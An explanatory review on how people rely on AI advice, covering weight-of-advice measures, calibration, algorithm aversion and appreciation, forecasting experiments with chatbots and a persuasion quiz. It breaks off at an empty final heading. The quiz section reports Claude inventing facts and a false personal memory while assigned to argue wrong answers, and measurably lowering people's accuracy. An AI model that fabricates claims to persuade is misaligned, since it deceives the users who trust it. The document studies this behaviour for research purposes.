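# Over-reliance on confident AI advice and how well users judge it

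## How reliance on advice and calibration are measured

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, a bakery owner with a rough estimate of what flour will cost in six months asks a chatbot, which gives a price, discusses harvests and freight rates in some detail, and recommends buying now. The owner over-relies on the chatbot by moving too far from the original estimate towards its price, and under-relies on it by moving too little.

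A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word and then trained further to answer questions. Its sentences are fluent whether or not they are accurate, so a wrong price can sound as certain as a right one.

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, according to 2025 figures cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). To measure how people use chatbots' advice, experiments largely borrow methods that psychologists developed decades before chatbots existed.

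### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment a person answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The person is the judge. The adviser may be another participant, a statistical formula or a chatbot. Because the first answer comes before the advice, the researcher can see how far the advice moved it. Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

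weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If the bakery owner first guesses 100, reads a forecast of 140 and settles on 130, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

The fraction is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who starts at 100, hears 102 and moves to 105 gets a weight of 2.5, and if the advice is exactly 100, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore limit the weights to between 0 and 1, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) did in *Algorithm appreciation*, or drop cases where the gap is small.

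The way the weight of advice is calculated can change a result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants forecast municipal figures, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice was a preset number, which the screen attributed to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weight of advice across participants was 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The researchers also fitted a single weight to all the forecasts for each adviser, which gives more influence to rounds with a large gap between the participant's initial forecast and the advice. The fitted weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, in the same order, so the city's system moved from last to first. All these differences fall within the uncertainty around the fitted weights, but the example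 shows the risk of comparing weights from studies that computed them differently.

When people choose between options rather than estimate a number, researchers often measure how often they change their first answer after seeing the AI's (the switch fraction) or how often the two answers match (the agreement fraction). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction also overstates the AI's influence, since a person may already have held the same view. For that reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

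How often people follow an AI's advice is a poor guide to how accurate their final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three, and people who follow it two times in three. All their final answers are right if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but only a third are right if they override it only when it is right.

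A better method sorts the disagreements by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. The table applies them to a hypothetical person who answers 100 two-option questions and disagrees with the AI on 50 of them.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 30 |
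| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 |

This person took 30 of the 40 chances to correct a mistake, but kept only 4 of the 10 right answers that the AI contradicted. The advice still raised the score by 24 questions because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. Heavy over-reliance can therefore occur alongside a large net benefit.

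Researchers define over-reliance in different ways, so rates from studies with different definitions are not equivalent. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted any wrong final answer that matched wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. Another ten looked only at cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed.

The rates also depend heavily on which situations the average includes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on teams answering questions with AI help, teams on average missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help (under-reliance) and gave up 1.7% of their initially right answers (over-reliance). But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance passed 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

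Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used lay participants and 7 simulated the AI. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, but few people write down an answer before they ask a chatbot. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, note that some researchers use this two-step sequence to make people think harder. Reliance may therefore be lower in the laboratory than at home, though Cau and Spano also cite experiments in which people using that sequence followed advice whether it was right or wrong.

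Reliance is also harder to measure in conversation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the many studies from around 2020 typically examined systems that return a single label. A chatbot may write several paragraphs, and a user may rely on only one sentence. Some researchers let the advice be free-form but keep the question simple. For example, Jones and colleagues had people choose between two answers, talk with a language model for up to five minutes, and choose again.

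### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose that the judge's errors and the adviser's are independent, and that neither tends to come out too high or too low. The best weight on the advice is then:

best weight = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical size of an error. If a judge puts weight w on the advice, the error in the final answer is w times the adviser's error plus 1 − w times the judge's own. The variance of the final answer is (1 − w)² times the judge's variance plus w² times the adviser's, and the formula gives the w that minimizes this sum. Liu and Sinchaisri use the Bayesian form of the same rule. In their version, a person treats their prior belief and the advice as two noisy readings of one quantity and weights each by its precision, the inverse of its variance.

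If a judge's errors have an SD of 20 and an adviser's errors have an SD of 10, the best weight on the advice is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8, which means moving 80% of the way towards it. The final answers then have an error SD of about 8.9, a little better than the adviser alone. A judge who moved only 30% of the way would have an error SD of about 14.3.

Now suppose the adviser's SD is actually 30, but the judge is misled by the adviser's tone and still gives the advice a weight of 0.8. The final answers then have an SD of about 24.3, which is worse than the judge's SD of 20 without advice. The best weight is 0.31, which gives an SD of about 16.6. Advice can therefore help even when the adviser's SD is 50% larger than the judge's, as long as the judge knows how inaccurate the adviser is. At a weight of 0.8, advice makes the final answers worse once the adviser's SD exceeds about 24.5.

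The judge never sees these variances. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the weights depend on perceived precision, which need not match actual precision. A confident answer causes over-reliance if it makes the adviser seem more precise than it is.

The benefit of averaging also depends on whether the judges' errors are independent. If two judges' errors each have an SD of 20, averaging their answers reduces the SD to about 14.1 when the errors are independent, but only to about 17.3 when they have a correlation of 0.5. A user who has read the same articles that shaped the model's answer therefore gains less from hearing it than the formula for independent errors implies, and may mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

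### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To weigh advice sensibly, users need some signal of when it is likely to be right, and confidence is the obvious candidate. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, an answer with a confidence score of 0.7 should have a 70% chance of being right (Cau and Spano). Overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average confidence.

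The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Logg and colleagues use an older version that adds the squares for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score and gives a range of 0 to 2.

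The table shows four ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers, seven of which are right. The discrimination column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
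| 70% on all ten | 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% on five (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 70% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% on the seven right, 50% on the three wrong | 78% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Stating 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated here, because 70% of the answers are correct, but it doesn't help a user decide which ones to check. Stating 90% every time is overconfident by 20 points, and its Brier score is no better than that of stating 50% every time. The pattern in the last row is somewhat overconfident on average, but its confidence levels distinguish every mistake from the correct answers, so it would be by far the most useful to a user. A chatbot that sounds equally sure of every answer resembles the patterns with constant confidence, however accurate it is.

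Cau and Spano measured calibration differently, using the expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The last row, the most useful pattern, scores 0.22, slightly worse than the flat 90%, which scores 0.20. A finding about calibration alone can therefore mislead.

People are often overconfident even without AI. When Jones and colleagues tried out their 30 reasoning questions on 90 students, the students got 47% right, but their average confidence was 64.3%. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, which inflates the gap. Cau and Spano had 128 people predict incomes in 20 cases without AI help, and classed 90.6% of the people as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident.

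### Whose confidence

Studies of AI advice use the word "confidence" for three things: the model's confidence in its answer, the user's confidence in the model's answer, and the user's confidence in their own final answer. Suppose a chatbot tells a bakery owner that flour prices will rise and states 90% confidence. The owner has had bad answers from it before and puts the chance that it is right at 60%. But a supplier has said the same thing, so the owner ends up 75% sure that prices will rise.

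The chatbot's 90% and the owner's 60% are both compared with how often the chatbot is right, and the 75% with how often the owner's final answers are right. The figures also influence one another, since people tend to believe confident speakers.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured users' confidence in themselves separately from their confidence in the AI. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and could use a plan from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which current models have long since surpassed. Before and after each task, they rated on a seven-point scale their confidence in planning the event and their confidence in the AI's information for planning it. In the second experiment, with 300 people, the researchers assigned the advice at random, and receiving it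 raised both ratings.

To tell whether advice has made people overconfident, researchers must compare their confidence with their accuracy both before and after the advice, because a rise in confidence can be justified. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds; his actual weight was 164. Among those who believed the advice came from an algorithm, average confidence in being within ten pounds rose from 71% to 80%. Since the advice was almost exactly right, they had good reason to be more confident.

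### Discounting, aversion and appreciation

The oldest finding in this field is that people give advice too little weight. If judge and adviser are equally accurate, the formula gives a best weight of 50%, but Logg and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments usually gave advice a weight of 30 to 35%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants adjusted to the adviser's apparent quality, but over a narrow range. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

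Yaniv et al. (2012) give one possible reason why people discount advice, which is that they know the reasons behind their own opinion but cannot see the reasons behind someone else's. If so, people should discount a chatbot's advice less than a bare number, because a chatbot gives its reasons at length. Other evidence suggests that people are simply attached to their own views. *Context of advice*, a review of this research, notes that people combine estimates well when none of them is their own. It also describes an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped participants' first estimates with the advice, and participants then favoured the figure they thought was theirs.

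Two well-known papers seem to have opposite findings on whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people forecast either the success of business students or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Human errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's on the students and 90 to 97% larger on the passengers. Before the rounds that counted for money, some participants saw the model's practice forecasts next to the true results, some saw only their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus.

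People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who had not. People who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, a term now commonly used for giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine.

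Logg and colleagues found the opposite of algorithm aversion and named it algorithm appreciation. They gave participants the same advice and changed only whether they credited it to people or to an algorithm. Both labels were truthful because the advice was an average of other people's estimates. In the photograph task, with 202 participants, the weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, who on average expected aversion.

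The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues never let participants see the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. Feedback about errors accounts for much of the difference. Participants' choices also depended on whose estimate they could choose instead. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without feedback, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

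People can show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as coming from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm as drawing on the estimates of 314. If those 314 people err independently and are each as accurate as the participant, the best weight on their average is above 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the single person. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34, which was more than the 0.24 they gave the person but far below the best weight.

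Later reviews examined when people favour AI and when they avoid it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for a personal touch. In all other contexts they favoured humans, by 0.50. This split depends partly on outside judgement, because coders rated how capable the AI would seem in each study, according to MIT Sloan's account of the work. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which had fallen almost to zero in the most recent years.

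Much of this evidence concerns people's attitudes, which poorly predict what they do with advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but their final donations did not differ across the three groups.

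## Forecasts made with a chatbot's help

Forecasting is a good test of AI advice because neither the participant nor the model can look up the answer. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and had them forecast six numbers for the end of the year. They excluded those who failed an attention check or never used the chatbot, leaving 991. The questions covered a share index of transport companies, migrants reaching Europe by sea, Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power behind the currency), commercial flights in operation, new AI research papers and the rouble's exchange rate. Each participant received $5, and three people drawn from the ten most accurate won another $100.

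Each participant had to consult one of three assistants at least once, and could then use it as much or as little as they liked. Two of the assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which was then two weeks old and among the strongest models. It had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. One assistant's prompt was based on the habits of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. It told the model to start from how often similar events had happened (the base rate), weigh the arguments on both sides and give a range. The other assistant's prompt told the model to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, which was instructed to give no forecasts.

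The error score for each question was the distance between forecast and outcome, divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. This puts questions with different units, such as flights and roubles, on the same scale. The researchers trimmed the largest and smallest 5% of errors and limited the rest to 3 SDs. The table shows the scores, where lower is better, next to the forecasts each GPT-4-Turbo assistant gave when the researchers asked it directly.

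| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast | Control group's error | Error with careful assistant | Error with overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sea arrivals | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
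| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

People with the careful assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the overconfident assistant had errors 28% smaller. The difference between these two groups, which both used GPT-4-Turbo, was not statistically significant.

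### Why a badly prompted assistant helped

The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were further from the truth than the careful assistant's on all six questions, yet its users did just as well as the careful assistant's users. The results for individual questions partly explain this. About nine-tenths of the net gain its users made over the control group came from the questions on the share index, the hash rate and the flights. Its users did about as well as the control group on sea arrivals, where the assistant's own forecast was 471% too high, and worse than the control group on the rouble.

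The flights result is harder to explain. The overconfident assistant's forecast was 46% too high, but its users had almost no error by this measure and did better than people whose assistant was only 4% off. This is probably because most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so the control group's guesses varied enormously and a 46% error was small by comparison. If a user copied the forecast and that error scored only 0.03, the control group's errors must have had an SD of roughly 15 times the true number of flights.

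Advice that is far off can therefore reduce the average error by moving the wildest guesses closer to the true figure. Suppose the true figure is 100, the assistant's forecast is 571 (471% too high), and two people each move halfway from their own guess to the forecast. The one who would have guessed 2,000 answers about 1,286, which cuts the error from 1,900 to 1,186. The one who would have guessed 80 answers about 326, which raises the error from 20 to 226. Their average error falls from 960 to 706, although the better forecaster's answer is much worse.

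If this is what happened, the overconfident assistant should look worse on a measure that extreme guesses barely affect, such as the median. Schoenegger and colleagues also compared medians. With the hash rate left out, the median scores averaged 0.11 for the careful assistant's users, 0.15 for the control group and 0.28 for the overconfident assistant's users. So the overconfident assistant improved the mean and worsened the median, as in the example.

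Many people seem to have confused the hash rate in one question with Bitcoin's price in dollars and so answered far too low. The overconfident assistant's users were at most half as likely to give a number that could have been the price, and their median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher than the other groups'. When the researchers dropped this question, the careful assistant's users had a gain of 41% over the control group, compared with 29% for the overconfident assistant's users. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two prompts is provisional. Both groups of users did better than the control group with or without the question.

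Schoenegger and colleagues instead favor the explanation that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. Their design can't separate this from the effect of the numbers themselves, because the control group's model was both weaker and barred from forecasting. Weaker forecasters gained no more than stronger ones, which seems to count against the idea that the assistants mainly corrected bad guesses. But this is a weak test, because the researchers judged skill from three short questions about other events, and the people they classed as more skilled were not significantly more accurate on the main task.

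The experiment also leaves open whether people would have done better alone. Every group had a chatbot, partly so that all participants would put in similar effort. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that even the good assistant could have reduced accuracy compared with no assistant, though they think it unlikely. No group had a human adviser. Participants gave only one forecast per question, so the weight of advice (how far it moved their forecasts) is unknown, and there are no confidence ratings to compare with their accuracy.

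### The City Manager Game

Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, the City Manager Game, includes two of these missing elements: a forecast made before the advice and a human expert for comparison. The 69 participants played it as a university course assignment. In each of 32 scored rounds, they read a card about a municipal problem, made a forecast, saw advice and forecast again. The final forecast counted for three-quarters of the points.

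The fitted weights given earlier, between 0.55 and 0.65, come from rounds in which participants saw only one adviser. When the city's own "enterprise" AI and the personal AI appeared together, participants gave the enterprise AI a weight of 0.37, the personal AI 0.28, and their own initial forecast 0.35.

Final forecasts were more accurate than initial ones in all three parts of the game. On a scale that ran up to 1,000, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 in the first part, from 55.8 to 35.3 in the second and from 69.3 to 41.1 in the third, reductions of 34% to 41%. These results are weak evidence of how good AI advice is, because the advice was preset. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second look, since no group forecast twice without advice.

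Each adviser also came with different tasks in a fixed order, so the effect of the label cannot be isolated. A cleaner comparison keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source. Vodrahalli and colleagues published data of this kind in 2022. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds that people changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether they thought the advice came from a human or an AI.

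The last part of the City Manager Game gives the best evidence on whether participants used the advice well. In some rounds, the researchers set the enterprise AI's number exactly as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so the average of the two was exactly right. Participants still missed by 24.9 on average. In comparable rounds without this adjustment, the average of the two AIs' numbers missed by 25.0 and participants missed by 30.3. In both cases, participants would have done better to ignore their own first guess and average the two AIs' numbers. Liu and Sinchaisri calculate that most of the error in the adjusted rounds came from the weight people kept on that first guess. This is under-reliance, though participants had no way of knowing that the two AIs' errors would cancel.

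In some rounds, participants had to type a short code before a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. Twenty of the 69 never saw it in ten such rounds. Participants succeeded in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and the limit was ten seconds, but in only 20% when it had ten characters and the limit was eight seconds. With the longest codes, they tried about twice as often as they succeeded, so they often failed because they ran out of time.

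The participants rated their confidence before and after the advice, but Liu and Sinchaisri analyse only the forecasts and the attempts to get advice. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a different experiment that did look at confidence and used real conversations. Some 300 managers predicted chip-maker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked in small groups, before everyone predicted again. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while the groups lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, and the groups gave fewer.

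The experiment covered only one company's shares over one month, so the result depends heavily on how their price happened to move. If the price had risen further, the more optimistic ChatGPT users might have made the more accurate forecasts. Decimals are a poor measure of confidence, since people may have copied the format of ChatGPT's answer. The managers also used a version of ChatGPT without live market data, which is a serious handicap in predicting a share price.

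### How accurate AI forecasters are now

GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4-Turbo, did significantly worse than the median human forecast in a 2023 tournament that Schoenegger and colleagues cite. It did not do significantly better than a strategy that used no information. The best AI forecasters of 2026, however, are about as accurate as professionals.

The most direct evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for bots that research and answer questions on their own. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. For the yes/no questions, Metaculus scores the median forecast of the ten best bots against the professionals' median. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists this score for each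 tournament.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points per question was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and the spring result was also a statistical tie. The professionals won 64% of the 99 spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots scored better than the professionals on numerical questions, the type Schoenegger and colleagues used, though there were only 21 of these.

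The best individual people keep a small lead over the bots. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in the summer four did. Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth, in late August 2026, while the summer Cup was still running. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

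Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with superforecasters, are more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably matched the superforecasters. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Forecasters can see that price, so a model could do well by repeating it. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. The comparison with superforecasters may still be fair, since beating the market is much harder than matching another forecaster, but it doesn't show how much the models add to the prices a user could look up on a betting site.

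Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises another objection in *Not So Fast*. It reports that models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it calls this a small sample. It also says that the professionals on Metaculus have beaten the bots by a large margin in every tournament, which is out of date because the margin was small in both 2026 tournaments.

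The specialized bots in these contests do more research than the chatbots most people consult do when a user types in a question. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several research tools in parallel, makes repeated forecasts and combines them. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give a standard model a news summary and a short prompt. Only one of these, running on GPT-5.1, finished in the top 20 of 173 in the spring. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, but chatbot users still get less research than a specialized bot does.

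An ordinary model forecasts better than most of its users. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the typical member of the public ranked below many language models on ForecastBench by October 2025. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a simple bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people. This exaggerates its skill, because the ranking rewards answering many questions. Among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it again came 33rd, slightly below the middle. But those 54 were keen forecasters, with more practice than most people who ask a chatbot about next year's prices.

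### The cost of deferring

These gains reduce the harm from over-reliance. By the weighting rule given earlier, an adviser as accurate as the user deserves half the weight, and a much more accurate one nearly all of it. A professional forecaster who simply copied the bot team in summer 2026 would have been almost as accurate on average, and could have improved by averaging the team's forecasts with their own. Someone with no forecasting experience would usually forecast much better by copying a good bot. In 2023, by contrast, someone who copied a badly prompted GPT-4-Turbo could be wrong by a factor of almost six.

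If the AI is much better than its users, the bigger risk is that they fail to benefit from it. The clearest sign is Ming's (2026) pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. It used yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three, but each entered their own forecast. Some teams had no AI, and the others had one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time.

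Ming measured accuracy by the Brier score multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 25. After the event, Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had worked.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
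| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| The market price | | 3.5 |

The average error for people with AI, weighted by group size, was 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 for people without it. The models alone had an error of 5.5. If everyone with AI had copied the models' forecasts, their average error would have fallen by more than half.

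The most worrying results came from the nine people who used the model to check a guess. They scored worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Someone who was always certain but right only 68% of the time would score about the same. In this sample, they also did much worse than people who copied the model's answer, although checking a guess sounds more careful. Ming's notes suggest that using the model made them surer of their first idea instead of leading them to question it. This looks like overconfidence, though with only nine people, the true average score could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 43.

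The nine who reasoned back and forth did better than any of the four models alone, but this doesn't show that anyone could do the same by adopting their method. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be wrong), so they may have been better forecasters to begin with. Ming therefore calls the comparison between styles descriptive, and plans a larger trial that assigns participants a style where possible.

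Another 30 people in the pilot used a small model that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. This took away most of the benefit for those who would otherwise have copied the AI's answers. They scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. Nearly everyone disliked the tool, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

Deference could also make group forecasts less accurate. Averaging many people's forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated, which is more likely if they all repeat the same model. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect in 2023 and found no consistent sign of it. The careful assistant's users had slightly better median scores than the control group, with or without the question about the hash rate. The overconfident assistant's users had better median scores than the control group when that question was included and worse ones when it was excluded.

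## Quiz answers after talking with an AI or a paid human adviser

None of the forecasting experiments paid a human adviser for results. Schoenegger, the lead author of the 2023 experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, later ran one that did, with a different team (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*). People took a ten-question quiz while chatting about each question with an adviser, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time. For each question, a random draw decided whether the adviser had to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

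### How the quiz worked

The researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and ran the quiz on 10 February 2025. About 350 people served as advisers, about 350 took the quiz with a human adviser and about 350 took it with Claude. A control group of 180 took the quiz alone.

Every question had two possible answers. About two-thirds of the questions were factual, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Some of these had an invented wrong option, such as the "Shiamesh" civilization. The rest were forecasts for two weeks ahead, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher than on the day of the quiz. Advisers saw the correct answers to the factual questions, so the quiz tested their persuasiveness rather than their knowledge. For the forecasts, they saw which way the figure had moved over the previous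 two weeks.

Quiz takers with an adviser spent two to three minutes on each question. They knew that the adviser could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they learned the correct answers only at the end. Everyone received £5. The 50 most persuasive human advisers, about one in seven, each won another £10, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers with an adviser and the 25 most accurate in the control group.

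Both AI and human advisers made things up when assigned a false answer to defend. When asked to argue that Charles Darwin did not sail on the Beagle, Claude said the ship was HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human adviser with the same task invented a ship called the Terrier.

### How often people followed each adviser

The table shows how often the quiz taker's answer matched the adviser's side. For forecasts, "correct" means the answer that continued the recent trend. The forecast rows are estimated from the other rows, given that forecasts made up about a third of the questions.

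| Questions | Side the adviser argued | With Claude | With a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| All | Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Factual only | Correct | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| Factual only | Incorrect | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| Forecasts only (estimated) | With the trend | 78% | 76% |
| Forecasts only (estimated) | Against the trend | 57% | 50% |

Claude had the higher rate in every row. Averaged across arguments for correct and incorrect answers, people's answers matched Claude's side 67.5% of the time and the human adviser's side 59.9%. Claude's lead was larger when arguing for incorrect answers, partly because people already answered so many questions correctly. When the researchers dropped 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group got right, Claude's lead in arguing for correct answers shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

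Participants gave no answer before the chat, so these figures are agreement fractions, which overstate the advisers' influence. The control group got 70.2% of the questions right, so someone who ignored the adviser would have matched correct advice roughly 70% of the time and incorrect advice roughly 30% of the time. Compared with that baseline, human advisers who argued for wrong answers had little influence.

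### Gains and losses in accuracy

Comparing accuracy with the control group's gives a better measure of influence. A forecast counts as right here only if it matched the outcome.

| Adviser | Side the adviser argued | Accuracy | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.2% | |
| Claude | Correct | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human | Correct | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude | Incorrect | 55.1% | −15.1 |
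| Human | Incorrect | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Incorrect advice could do more harm than correct advice could do good, because people answering alone were right more than twice as often as they were wrong. Claude's correct advice fixed about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points), while its incorrect advice spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 of 70.2). For human advisers, the figures were 26% and 11%. With either adviser, correct advice was roughly twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as incorrect advice was to spoil a right one. People resisted bad advice to some extent, probably because they often knew the answer.

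Half the advice in the quiz was incorrect, and the gains from correct advice nearly cancelled the losses from incorrect advice. People advised by Claude were about 1.5 points less accurate than people who answered alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with a human adviser were as accurate as those who answered alone.

### When the AI adviser is the better choice

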